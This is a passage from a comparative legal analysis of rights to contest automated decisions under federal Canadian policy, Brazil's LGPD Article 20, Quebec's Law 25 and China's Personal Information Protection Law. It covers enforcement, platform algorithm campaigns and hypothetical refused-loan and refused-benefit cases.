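The researcher Fenwick McKelvey told Research Money that the assessment's questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. This is a serious problem because a single mitigation point can change a system's level. Departments still score their own systems, despite the later amendments.

Other critics want stronger human oversight. The advocacy group AIGS Canada called for it in its response to the fourth review, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), along with continuous monitoring and safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. That standard seems excessive for a tool that sorts routine visa applications, though continuous monitoring would be useful even there. Policy Options' *Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026)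 cites immigration errors and breakdowns in social assistance as examples of services failing without human judgment. When it announced the register, the government said that responsible use of AI can improve both operations and decisions.

Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the Directive, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on AI risk management in Canada. The deadline probably did not apply to systems, like the electronic travel authorisation, that predate the Directive's April 2020 cut-off and have not changed enough to fall within its scope. The annual compliance summary proposed in the fourth review would be a good place to report how many departments met the deadline.

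### Private companies after the lapsed bill

Canada has no federal equivalent of the Directive for private companies, though Quebec has its own statute. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated private-sector AI, but it died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, according to *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*. In June 2026 the government launched a national strategy and promised new legislation over the next five years, according to Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). A month later it opened a consultation on AI transparency that covers deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026). Those subjects do not obviously include automated refusals of loans or jobs.

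### The refused application in court

In version A of the test case, the applicant for a federal benefit could take her refusal to court. If the judge followed the Chinook rulings, the employee's click would probably count as a human decision unless the applicant could show that the employee had not considered her application, using records that the agency might not have kept. She might be owed a fairer process than a visa applicant, since judges set a low standard for visas partly because nobody has an unqualified right to enter Canada.

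If the agency's reasons consisted only of a score below a threshold, or ignored a document she had submitted, her best argument might be that the refusal was unreasonable, whether a person or software made it. In version B, the refused borrower has no federal AI statute to use against the bank because the bill lapsed.

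## Brazil and Quebec on who must do the reviewing

Privacy laws in Brazil and Quebec, which cover both companies and public bodies, let people contest decisions that software made alone. A Brazilian company must review the decision if the person asks, but it can have software do so. A Quebec business must let the person present their case to an employee who is able to review the decision, although the law does not expressly require that employee to reconsider it.

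| | Brazil, Article 20 | Quebec, section 12.1 (businesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions that affect a person's interests | Decisions based exclusively on automated processing of personal information |
| Notice that software decided | Not required by Article 20 | Required by the time the business announces the decision |
| Explanation on request | Criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | Data used, reasons, and main factors and parameters |
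| Reconsideration | Review on request, by a person or by software | Chance to submit observations to an employee able to review the decision |
| Regulator | Data protection authority (ANPD) | Commission d'accès à l'information |

### How Brazil removed the human reviewer

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, dates from August 2018 and applies to individuals, companies and public bodies (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)*, 2018, art. 1). Article 20 originally entitled people to have an automated decision reviewed by a "natural person", meaning a human being. Nazareno and Pinheiro explain, in an analysis on the Chamber of Deputies' website, that the government removed those words later that year through a provisional measure, an executive act that has the force of law while Congress considers it.

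When Congress turned the measure into a statute in 2019, it tried to restore the human reviewer with a clause requiring a natural person to carry out the review. The ANPD was to regulate this requirement, taking account of an organisation's type and size or the volume of data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause on 8 July, and Congress upheld the veto that October. Serpro, the federal government's IT company, says in *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* that one algorithm may therefore review another's decision.

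The remaining right is broad in other respects. It expressly covers decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, according to the current text reproduced in Schlottfeldt's *Revisão de decisão tomada com base em tratamento automatizado*. People can also ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind a decision. If a company withholds this as a trade secret, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination, according to course slides from the University of São Paulo.

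### The argument over the veto

Bolsonaro explained the veto to the Senate in Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019). He argued that opening every solely automated decision to human review would ruin the business plans of many companies, especially startups. He said it would also interfere with banks' credit risk assessments and reduce the supply of credit to consumers, which would affect inflation and monetary policy. The economy and science ministries, the comptroller general's office and the central bank had all recommended the veto.

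The warning about inflation seems far-fetched. Employees would have had to review only contested decisions, and the message contains no estimate of how many there would be or what reviewing them would cost. Congress had also anticipated the concern about startups by telling the ANPD to consider an organisation's size. It was unclear how far the ANPD could have gone, though. CGI.br (2019), Brazil's internet steering committee, published a proposal for a panel discussion on whether the authority could ever have allowed an automated review.

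Critics replied that the veto made the right to review meaningless. Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso* argued that human review was meant to catch discrimination and errors in automated models, and that a second machine would not catch them. Sardinha (2022), in *Direito à informação e à revisão de decisões informatizadas*, weighed the risk of perpetuating unfair decisions against the concern that human review would discourage digital businesses.

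Whether an automated review helps depends on what went wrong. Suppose a bank's records show only half of an applicant's income. Once she corrects the figure, the bank can run the model again, which may get her the loan sooner than waiting for an employee to review the decision. But if the model gives everyone in her occupation a lower score, running it again will produce the same refusal. A different model might approve her, but Article 20 does not require the bank to use one. The critics are therefore right about faulty models but less so about faulty data.

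### Brazil's rule since 2019

Article 20 still lets a company assign the review to an employee, but it sets no standard for the review. Silva and Cruz found that the ANPD had not issued regulations on the article, which left scholars and courts to interpret it. If the ANPD now tried to require human reviewers, companies would probably object that Congress had upheld the veto of that requirement.

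European law is of limited help in interpreting Brazil's rules. Maranhão, of the University of São Paulo, and a co-author argue that these rules differ from the EU's because legislators framed them around a right to review. Unlike a bank under the GDPR, a bank in Brazil needs no special justification to let software refuse a loan, but it must be ready to review the refusal.

Brazil's credit register law gives borrowers a similar right. They can learn the main elements and criteria of a risk analysis and request a review of a decision made exclusively by automated means, according to slides published by Brazil's Federal Senate. The wording quoted in the slides does not specify a human reviewer either.

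In June 2026, a committee of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers that includes human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). If enacted, the bill would reverse the effect of the veto for the decisions it covers.

Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, has passed the Senate but not the Chamber. In June 2026, the Chamber's president postponed the vote until he had talked to the Senate, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro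 de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

### The employee who can review in Quebec

Quebec added its rules on automated decisions through Law 25, a 2021 statute that amended separate privacy Acts for businesses and public bodies. The rules have applied since 22 September 2023. Those for businesses are in section 12.1 of the Act reproduced in Québec Official Publisher's *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector* (1993).

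In Quebec, a business that uses personal information to make a decision exclusively by automated processing must tell the person so no later than when it announces the decision. In this respect the rule helps people more than Brazil's Article 20 does, since a borrower who doesn't know that software refused her has little reason to ask for a review. But the notice can arrive in the refusal letter, so it does not give her a chance to opt out.

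If she asks, the business must tell her what personal information it used, the reasons for the decision, the main factors and parameters behind it, and her right to have the information corrected. Separately, it must give her a chance to submit observations to a member of staff "in a position to review the decision". A call centre employee who can only read out the refusal would presumably not qualify.

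The Act does not require the employee to have training, to be independent of the team that runs the model, to reply by a deadline or to explain why she kept the original decision. A right to be heard by someone who can change the decision implies that the employee should at least consider what the applicant tells her, but the Act would be stronger if it stated this.

In another respect, Quebec's rule is stricter than the GDPR. Section 12.1 applies even to decisions without serious effects, and it has no exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract or that a person has consented to. A lender therefore cannot escape the duty by getting consent to automated processing in its application form. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Scoring and the CJEU Decision on SHUFA* also contrasts Quebec's rule with the limits in the European one.

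The Act also requires businesses to keep the information used in a decision for at least a year, which should help an applicant show that a figure was wrong. But it does not expressly require them to record what the reviewing employee did.

A witness told a federal parliamentary committee that Canada's proposed privacy and AI bill, which later lapsed, should provide for human review of automated decisions, somewhat as Quebec does. In the testimony, published by openparliament.ca, the witness cited media reports of people who were denied credit because of errors in their information. Quebec's combination of an explanation, a right of correction and access to an employee suits such cases well.

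### Public bodies and the word "exclusively"

Section 65.2 of Quebec's public-sector Act gives people similar rights against government bodies. A guidance sheet, Gouvernement du Québec's *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, sets out four questions for deciding whether the section applies:

1. Does the body make a decision about an individual?
2. Will the decision affect that person?
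3. Does it rely on personal information?
4. Does it rest exclusively on automated processing, without human intervention that has a real effect?

If the answer to any question is no, section 65.2 does not apply. The examples of effects include refusing financial aid, rejecting a job application and affecting access to health services.

The sheet tells public bodies to give the person the information she needs to submit observations, such as the reviewing employee's contact details. A right to reach an employee is not much use if the letter gives only a general mailbox. Public bodies must also assess the privacy risks of a new system and consult their privacy committee from the start. The sheet recommends an algorithmic impact analysis but, unlike the federal Directive, does not require one.

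The fourth question is meant to cover human reviewers who are involved in name only. If an official approves every output without affecting the result, the rule still applies to the decision. But the "real effect" test comes from guidance for public bodies, and the private-sector Act has only the word "exclusively".

Commentators on the rule for businesses read "exclusively" in slightly different ways. According to Mondaq, it seems to exclude software that helps a human decision-maker. Caron, in *Law 25*, an article for an advisory firm, defines an exclusively automated decision as one made "without any human involvement", but treats a decision as outside the rule if there was *significant* human intervention. The Commission would have good reason to apply the government's test to businesses too, since the two Acts have the same purpose and the same law added both rules.

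### Penalties and enforcement

In Brazil, a company that ignores a request for review risks sanctions under Article 52 of the LGPD, including fines of up to 2% of its revenue in the country, capped at R$50 million per infraction. However, answering the request with a second automated refusal is probably enough to comply with Article 20.

Quebec's Commission can impose an administrative penalty on a business that fails to inform someone about an automated decision or denies them the chance to submit observations. The maximum is C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Commission must first notify the business and hear its response. The business can avoid the penalty by agreeing to fix the problem and then doing so. Anyone can file a complaint, even anonymously.

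The Act also provides for fines of up to C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for certain offences. These include disobeying an order from the Commission, but the list does not name section 12.1. Neither kind of penalty specifically targets an employee who hears every applicant but never changes a decision.

*Transparence et vie privée* (2026), the Commission d'accès à l'information's report on the laws, proposes limiting administrative penalties to breaches that the Commission can establish objectively. These penalties would easily cover a missing notice but might not cover a careless review. The report also recommends requiring an algorithmic impact analysis for AI systems intended to make automated decisions about people.

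In the report's abridged version, the chapters on data protection and the Commission's work mention no decision that depended on section 12.1 or 65.2. A few general web searches also found none. They did not cover the Canadian legal databases CanLII and SOQUIJ or decisions by Brazil's ANPD and courts, so there may be such rulings in Quebec or Brazil.

Limited resources may be one reason for the lack of visible enforcement in Quebec. The annual budget of the Commission d'accès à l'information rose from C$8.3 million in 2021–22 to C$12.2 million in 2026–27, and its authorised staff from 73 to 92, but the Commission considers this insufficient for its added duties. It also doubts that giving individuals control over their data protects them adequately, because organisations have much more power, and this doubt extends to review on request.

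### The refused loan

Suppose first that, in version B of the test case, the bank's system sends the refusal without any employee being involved. In Brazil, the applicant can ask for a review and for the criteria behind the decision. The bank may then run its software again and send a second refusal without anyone reading her application.

In Quebec, a lender must tell a loan applicant that software made the decision, explain it if she asks, and let her put her case to an employee who can review it. These duties apply only if the provincial Act covers the lender, which is easier to establish for a credit union than for a federally regulated bank. If the lender's letter omits the notice, she can complain to the Commission, but a penalty would not get her the loan.

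If an employee had confirmed the refusal in under a minute, the bank could argue in Brazil that the decision was no longer *solely* automated and that the applicant had lost her right to a review. She could reply that the score was itself an automated decision, as in the SCHUFA case, because Article 20 expressly covers decisions that define a credit profile. Even if she won the right to a review, software could carry it out.

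The Quebec lender could make the same argument about the word "exclusively". If the Commission applied the government's "real effect" test, the outcome would depend on whether the employee could have approved the loan and had considered doing so. Even if the applicant loses on that point, another part of the Act lets her ask for the contents of any credit agency report or recommendation the lender consulted, and find out whether the refusal was based on it. She has that right whether a person or software made the decision.

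## China's right to refuse automated decisions

China's Personal Information Protection Law lets a person refuse a solely automated decision that has a major effect on her rights and interests. The law took effect on 1 November 2021 and covers both companies and government bodies. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) lists no exceptions to the law's rules on automated decisions, so, as in Quebec, the person's consent does not remove the protection. But the law does not specify what an organisation must do after a refusal, and a few seconds of human involvement may be enough to stop the right from applying.

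### The three paragraphs of Article 24

The right is in Article 24, which deals with automated decision-making. Article 73 defines the term as using a computer program to automatically analyse or assess someone's habits, interests, finances, health or credit, and then making a decision.

The first paragraph of Article 24 requires organisations to make their automated decision-making transparent and its results fair. It also bans unreasonable differences in prices and other terms, mainly targeting online platforms that use customers' data to charge regular customers more than new ones. Wen and Zhu (2025) report in *从消费者权到个人信息保护* that some platforms have instead kept regular customers out of promotions, and that consumers very rarely win in court. Lv (2026) reports in *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* that the Supreme People's Court included algorithmic price discrimination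 in its September 2026 guidance on AI disputes.

The second paragraph covers marketing and content that software selects for a particular person. The organisation must also offer a version that ignores their personal characteristics, or give them an easy way to refuse. This is an opt-out and does not require human review.

Only the third paragraph might lead to a human taking part in the decision. If an automated decision may have a major effect on someone, she can ask for an explanation. In the English text of the National People's Congress's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), she can also object to the organisation "making the decision only through automated decision making". The word "only" limits this right but does not appear in the part about explanations, so an applicant could be entitled to an explanation of a decision that she has no right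 to refuse.

An applicant may not have to wait for the result before objecting. Yuan Wang of Tsinghua University argues in *The Legitimacy and Realization of Right to Refusing Solely Automated Decision-making* (2022) that the right lets people take part throughout the process and is not just a remedy afterwards. On that reading, it can also work as an opt-out if the applicant knows in time that software will decide. Article 17 requires organisations to tell people in advance how they will process personal information and how to exercise their rights, but it does not expressly require a warning that no human will be involved.

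### What the law leaves undefined

The law does not define "major effect". *自动化决策权利对抗体系的完善* (Niu and Chen, 2024) limits it to a real negative effect on a person's rights and obligations. A loan refusal would probably qualify, while an unwanted film recommendation would not. A loan approved at a slightly higher interest rate is harder to place, as is a job application that software moves from the top of a list to the middle.

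Liu and Zhao (2024), two staff members at a Shanghai district court, call the third paragraph vague in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* and write that courts lack specific rules for applying it. They propose that a judge first decide whether the decision had a major effect, then examine the content of the explanation and whether it was detailed enough for the context, and finally apply the ordinary rules on civil liability. Their proposal concerns explanations, so it would not settle what "only" means in the right to refuse.

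The law has no test for meaningful human involvement, so it is unclear whether the right still applies when a human reviews a decision only nominally. It also sets no standard for the reviewer's training, access to the file or authority to disagree with the software.

The most serious gap in Article 24 is that it does not specify what must happen after a person refuses an automated decision. A bank, for example, might have an employee decide the application afresh or check the software's answer, or it might reply that it has no manual process and close the application. The article also sets no deadline and does not suspend the original decision in the meantime. Niu and Chen likewise criticise the lack of procedural remedies.

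Article 16 might help, because it bars organisations from denying a service to people who withhold consent to the use of their data. However, an applicant who wants a human decision may be willing to let the bank use her data. Article 16 also has an exception for data that is necessary for the service, and a lender can hardly assess a loan without financial information.

Technical standards may provide more detail. China's cybersecurity standards body issued a standard on automated decisions that took effect on 1 October 2025, according to MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025). It includes special requirements for education, employment and loan approvals. A standard can guide a bank's procedures but cannot amend Article 24.

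### The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

Four government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued separate rules that took effect on 1 March 2022. These Provisions apply to internet services that use algorithms to supply information to users, such as news feeds, search engines, shopping sites and apps that assign work. The table draws on the text in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022).

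| Duty | What people get | Must a person review the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch-off option (Article 17) | A feed that ignores their characteristics, or a way to turn recommendations off | No; the user leaves the system |
| Explanation (Article 17) | An explanation if the algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests | No |
| Minors and older people (Articles 18 and 19) | Suitable services, with safeguards against addiction for minors and fraud for older people | No |
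| Workers (Article 20) | Protection of pay, rest and holidays | No |
| Consumers (Article 21) | No unreasonable differences in prices or other terms | No |
| Complaints (Article 22) | A convenient channel, a clear procedure and a time limit for a response | Not specified |
| Filing (Article 24) | Published information about the algorithm | No |

Users can also delete the labels a service has attached to them, such as an assumed interest in luxury goods. An earlier draft would have banned discriminatory or biased labels, but the agencies dropped that wording from the final version.

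For a delivery rider, the platform's duty to workers matters more than the option to switch off the algorithm. The platform must maintain and improve its algorithms for assigning orders, pay, working hours and rewards. But if the app gives a rider fewer orders after a road closure makes a delivery late, the rider has no right to have a manager consider the closure. Even if riders count as users, switching off the algorithm would not help, because the platform would then have to stop providing the related service, which presumably means the rider would get no orders.

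The complaint channel comes closest to review on request. Platforms must handle complaints promptly and report the outcome. An employee may well do this, but the Provisions do not require human involvement, so a platform could probably answer with software, much as a Brazilian company can. Article 11 mentions "manual intervention" only as a way to control what appears on front pages and in lists of popular searches, not as a way to review decisions about people.

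Only providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file. Within ten working days of launch, they must submit details including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment of it. The filing gives the regulator an overview of the system but does not require anyone to check individual results. The Provisions set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches such as a missing switch-off option. These fines apply only if no other law governs the breach and either the provider refuses to correct it or the case is serious.

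### Government decisions

Article 33 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the law to state bodies, subject to a few special rules, none of which concerns automated decisions. Xixin Wang, a law professor at Peking University, therefore concludes that people have the same right to refuse against a government agency as against a company (Wang 2026, in *China*). Article 37 extends the rules for state bodies to other organisations legally authorised to manage public affairs.

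One of the special rules weakens the right in practice. Under Article 35, in the National People's Congress's translation, a state body need not notify people about its use of their data if notifying them would hinder its duties. If an agency relied on this exception, an applicant might not know there was an automated decision to refuse.

Xixin Wang knows of no case in which a citizen has sued the government over an automated administrative decision. The best-known scandal involved Covid health codes, which restricted people's movements if they turned red. In 2022, officials in Henan province gave red codes to people planning to protest against a banking fraud. The authorities demoted only a few low-ranking officials. A right to refuse solely automated decisions would have given the would-be protesters little protection, because officials had interfered with the system.

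Some Chinese scholars want limits that apply before an agency automates anything. In *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, Li Qing of Nanjing University argues that an agency should need the applicant's consent if a system goes beyond the agency's existing legal powers and replaces officials in granting benefits, and new legal authority if a system replaces them in imposing burdens. China's Administrative Penalty Law, for example, covers cameras that collect evidence of traffic offences but not platforms that issue the penalties automatically. Fu (2025), in *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构*, would require especially strong statutory authority for fully automated decisions that rely on machine learning. These proposals are more promising for welfare claimants than Article 24 because they would not depend on a citizen knowing about the software and objecting to it.

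### Judges and AI

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bar AI from deciding in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only for reference and remain responsible for their rulings. They can also choose not to use it.

Under the same opinions, courts are to expand their use of AI to review evidence, find similar cases and draft legal documents. The opinions also support software that warns judges when they depart from the usual standards of judgment. A judge who receives a warning keeps full authority over the ruling, but she has a reason to follow the usual standards if her superiors also see the warning. The opinions do not require her to record how the software influenced her ruling. A survey of AI in criminal justice by the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford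 describes training in China as neither mandatory nor systematic.

Zhang Jun, the court's president, warned in a March 2026 report to the national legislature that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

### A right to object, a human decision or a duty

Scholars disagree about whether the third paragraph of Article 24 only gives people a right to object or imposes a duty to involve a person from the start. The difference matters most for people who never object. If it is only a right to object, a bank can let software refuse loans without involving an employee until a customer complains.

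The wording supports a right to object rather than a ban. Legislators wrote in the first paragraph that organisations "may not" set unreasonable prices, but they wrote that an individual "shall have the right" to refuse an automated decision. If they had wanted a ban, they could have used "may not" again. A right to object also requires fewer human reviews than a ban, because customers who are happy with a quick automated answer can keep it.

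Yuan Wang treats the right as an indirect route to human involvement. According to Wang, EU law obliges organisations to keep a human in the process, whereas Chinese legislators gave individuals a right to avoid overburdening the AI industry. The best argument for a right to a human decision is that the applicant objects to the absence of a person, which only a person's involvement can remedy. If a bank could respond by simply closing her file, using the right would leave her no better off.

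Niu and Chen read Article 24 as both a prohibition and a source of rights. The best argument for a duty is Green's argument against review on request, that many people lack the knowledge or means to object. This is a good reason to amend the law, but such a duty is difficult to find in the present text.

Weng (2025) discusses government decisions in *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用* and rejects reading the clause either as a prohibition or purely as a right. Weng calls the clause relatively crude and prefers a compromise that would be less adversarial and apply the right more widely.

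The most convincing reading combines two of these positions. The individual has to object, as the wording suggests, but the organisation must then have a person decide. No binding text confirms that the organisation has this duty.

### The refused loan and the refused benefit

In version B of the test case, suppose first that the bank's software sends the refusal by itself. The applicant can ask for an explanation and refuse to accept a solely automated decision. *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (Wang, 2024) describes how lenders' models may draw on online shopping and social networks, and can misjudge people who leave few traces there, so an explanation could be valuable. If the applicant shops mainly with cash, an employee could look at her payslips instead, but the bank might argue that it doesn't have to offer her that assessment.

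If an employee confirmed the refusal in under a minute, the bank could say that it did not decide *only* by automated means. Xixin Wang describes the right as covering decisions "with no human participation", and on a literal reading one click counts as participation. The applicant would then lose the right to refuse the decision.

She could reply that the employee had no real influence. *自动化行政中的人工干预机制* (Shi, 2022) supports her point with its finding that automated equipment had come to dominate police officers as well as the public. A court that accepted this could treat the employee's click as part of the automated process, but Article 24 does not require it to. Her request for an explanation is stronger, because that right does not depend on the word "only".

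If she sued for damages, the court would also have to consider fault. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that, under the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinions, a person suing over harm from AI must generally prove fault unless a law provides otherwise. Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law does provide otherwise, making an organisation liable for harm from infringing someone's rights in their personal information unless it proves that it was not at fault. She would still have to show that the bank had infringed her rights, which again depends on the employee's click.

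In version A, the benefits agency could make the same argument about its employee. If no employee took part, though, the applicant is probably in a stronger position than the borrower. A bank can choose not to lend, but an agency legally required to decide benefit claims presumably cannot drop her claim just because she refused the software's decision, so an official would have to decide it.

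## How China enforces its algorithm rules

China's regulators enforce their rules on algorithms mainly through campaigns that press large platforms to change how they treat customers and workers. By May 2026, 14 companies had made 139 commitments in response to the latest campaign. There is much less evidence that anyone enforces the right to refuse a solely automated decision. Citizens have apparently never sued a public body over such a decision, and a user who won a case over a platform's algorithm in a Beijing court did so under contract law.

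### What filing does

Filing under the 2022 Provisions is the most routine form of oversight, but it does not involve checking individual results. A bank would usually not have to file its credit model, since the model does not supply information to the public.

A filing may not help a company much in a dispute. In a case discussed below, a platform submitted its filing as evidence, but the judges could not tell whether it related to the decision the user was challenging.

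### The campaign on platform algorithms

In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a campaign on platform algorithms together with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The main targets listed in TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) included feeds that keep showing people the same kind of content, manipulation of trending topics, higher prices for loyal customers, and harm to gig workers such as food delivery riders. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance*, the campaign ran until 14 February 2025 and also aimed to improve services for children and older people.

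Companies did much of the checking themselves. They had to inspect their own algorithms by the end of 2024, according to Global Neighbours' *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China’s Internet Platforms Fairer*. Lim (2024) reported in *Beijing’s internet censors have a new target* that companies had three months in all to fix their algorithms. Self-inspection is quick because companies know their own systems, but it also lets them decide which problems to report.

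The authorities wanted to stop platforms from tightening delivery times, which Xinhua (2024) linked to the pressure on riders to avoid delays. Global Neighbours reports that Meituan and Ele.me, two of the largest delivery platforms, responded with systems to prevent rider fatigue and began removing penalties for late deliveries. Shopping platforms revised their refund policies, and the video apps Douyin and Kuaishou worked on making their algorithms more transparent.

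In January 2026, the regulator issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that platforms should avoid, including discriminatory order allocation, unfair pricing and excessive delivery penalties. The list covers food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reported that the regulator urged representatives of 19 major platforms at a February meeting to fix the listed problems.

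By 8 May 2026, when the first results came out, fourteen platforms had made 63 improvements and 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Meituan announced 13 measures, including more openness about how it assigns orders, new overtime rules, and consultation with riders, academics and the public. The travel site Qunar set up a task force on price transparency and promised better feedback channels and better records.

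These figures measure what companies did or promised, not how many riders got more time or how many customers stopped overpaying. TechNode's report mentions no penalties, though regulators may have imposed some. The threat of a large fine may be enough to make companies comply. In serious cases, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

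### Delivery times, rider scores and appeals

Delivery platforms have made the most concrete changes. The table shows the time limits and rest rules for riders in Shanghai. Most of it comes from the Shanghai market regulator's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply to a member of the city's legislature. The Meituan rule comes from Workers' Daily's *"防疲劳"机制实行一年* (2026).

| Subject | Rule | Set by |
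|---|---|---|
| Speed used to calculate delivery time | No more than 15 km/h on average | National standard, December 2025 |
| Trips of up to 3 km | At least 30 minutes | Shanghai industry code, 2023 |
| Trips of 3 to 5 km | At least 45 minutes | Shanghai industry code, 2023 |
| Rest at Taobao Shangou | Reminder after 4 hours of continuous work; 20-minute log-off after 11 hours | Platform |
| Rest at Meituan | Forced log-off after 12 hours of deliveries | Platform |

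A 3 km ride takes 12 minutes at 15 km/h, so the Shanghai code leaves a rider at least 18 minutes to collect the food, wait at traffic lights and find the customer's door. That is reasonable for most short trips, but not if the restaurant is 20 minutes late. However, the national standard is only a recommendation, and the Shanghai regulator confirmed that no national or local law sets a specific delivery time.

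Platforms also add time automatically when they infer from their data that a rider cannot enter an office building or that a restaurant is slow. This should prevent many unfair late marks without anyone having to complain. But a rider delayed by something the software does not detect, such as a broken lift, still needs someone to appeal to.

Scores have partly replaced fines for delivery riders. *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026) dates the removal of late-delivery penalties to early 2026. In a second reply, *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026), the Shanghai regulator says that Meituan rates its riders on activity, service, contribution and safety. The safety score, which is based on traffic offences, accidents and service, has the most influence on who gets orders. Riders with a low score get fewer orders or have to take safety training.

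Losing orders can cost a rider more than a small fine, and the reason is harder to see. For example, if a car hits a rider who was waiting at a red light, the accident might lower her safety score. A person could read the police report and correct the score. It is unclear whether anyone at Meituan or its competitors hears such appeals, and the 2022 Provisions require a complaint channel but not a human decision. Consulting riders, as Meituan has promised to do, could improve the scoring rules but would not settle individual disputes.

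A fixed limit on working hours can sometimes protect workers better than human review. Workers' Daily interviewed Wan Denghui, a rider whom Meituan's system had logged off more than 200 times in just over a year. He had been working more than ten hours a day because he needed the money, and said he now felt less tired. Some experts want the limit to be more flexible, partly because fatigue is hard to measure. But riders in debt would then have good reason to ask for exceptions, and managers short of riders would have good reason to grant them.

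Ride-hailing drivers have also had to adapt to platform scoring. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) did fieldwork with drivers in Beijing, Wuhan, Zibo and Wuhu for *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*. They found that drivers commonly "nurture" their accounts, working to maintain their standing with the platform even when the extra effort does not bring matching pay. They also describe a gap between official rules and what platforms do. The study does not measure the effect of the 2026 negative list, but it is a reason not to take the companies' commitments as proof of change.

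### Penalties for automated decisions

Few official penalties have concerned automated decisions. Charles Chao Wang (2025), in *Law and Practice of Personal Data Protection in the Digital World*, studied two sets of cases:

| | Cyberspace Administration and local agencies | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2021 to December 2023 | 2019 to 2024 |
| Cases | 51 | 1,233 |
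| Violations recorded | 74 | 1,516 |
| Violations involving automated decisions | No separate category | 6 |
| Common problems | Weak security, undisclosed rules, no consent | Illegal or excessive collection of data |

The six violations are 0.4% of the ministry's total. By comparison, it recorded 949 cases of illegal data collection. Some or all of the six may have involved targeted advertising rather than refusals of loans or jobs.

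The first group of agencies mostly gave warnings. They imposed only three fines, including 8.026 billion yuan for the ride-hailing company DiDi and 50 million yuan for the academic database CNKI. The DiDi fine concerned users' data and national security, not a customer's right to a human decision.

The counts have gaps. All 49 local cases came from Jiangsu province or the city of Shenzhen, and Wang thinks other provinces may not have published theirs. The figures also mostly predate the November 2024 campaign. Even so, if regulators had prioritized the right to refuse, it would probably have appeared in at least one of the more than 1,200 cases.

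### What the audits can check

Regular audits could find problems that nobody complains about. The Personal Information Protection Law has always required organisations to audit their own compliance, and more detailed audit rules took effect in May 2025. Regulators can also order an organisation to have an audit.

An organisation must separately assess the risks before it uses personal information to make automated decisions. As Charles Chao Wang explains, the assessment has to consider three things:

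1. whether the purpose and method of using the data are lawful, reasonable and necessary;
2. how the use affects people's rights, and what security risks it creates;
3. whether the safeguards are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk.

The organisation must keep the assessment for at least three years, so an auditor can start by asking whether one exists. Since the audit covers compliance with the whole law, it should also cover Article 24, including whether decisions are transparent and fair and whether customers can refuse them.

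An auditor examining a bank might pick 50 customers who objected to an automated refusal and find out what happened next. That would be far more informative than reading the bank's privacy policy. But if Article 24 does not require the bank to have an employee decide the application again, the auditor has no clear standard for judging the bank's response. An audit also does not give those customers a new decision.

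### Lawsuits against public bodies

In a 2026 report, Xixin Wang found no lawsuit by a citizen over an automated government decision and identified implementation as the biggest problem. Wang also notes that nobody has systematically studied how much of China's administration is automated. It is therefore impossible to tell whether people could have refused thousands of decisions or relatively few.

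The enforcement bureau of the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area keeps an official in the process but uses AI to analyse evidence, assess cases, draft documents and suggest penalties. In *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of model cases published by a Beijing Communist Party office, the bureau reports that the time needed to assess whether to open a case fell from three hours to five seconds.

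The system compares proposed penalties with official guidelines and alerts staff when the law allows a lighter penalty or none. This could well make penalties more consistent. But each market regulation officer handles about 15 times the city's average caseload, so officers may have little time to question the system's suggestions. Because the bureau describes the software as assistance, a penalized business would struggle to argue that the decision was solely automated.

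### Lawsuits against companies

Individuals have sued companies over algorithms, with mixed results. The published accounts of the cases below do not show anyone winning by using the right to refuse.

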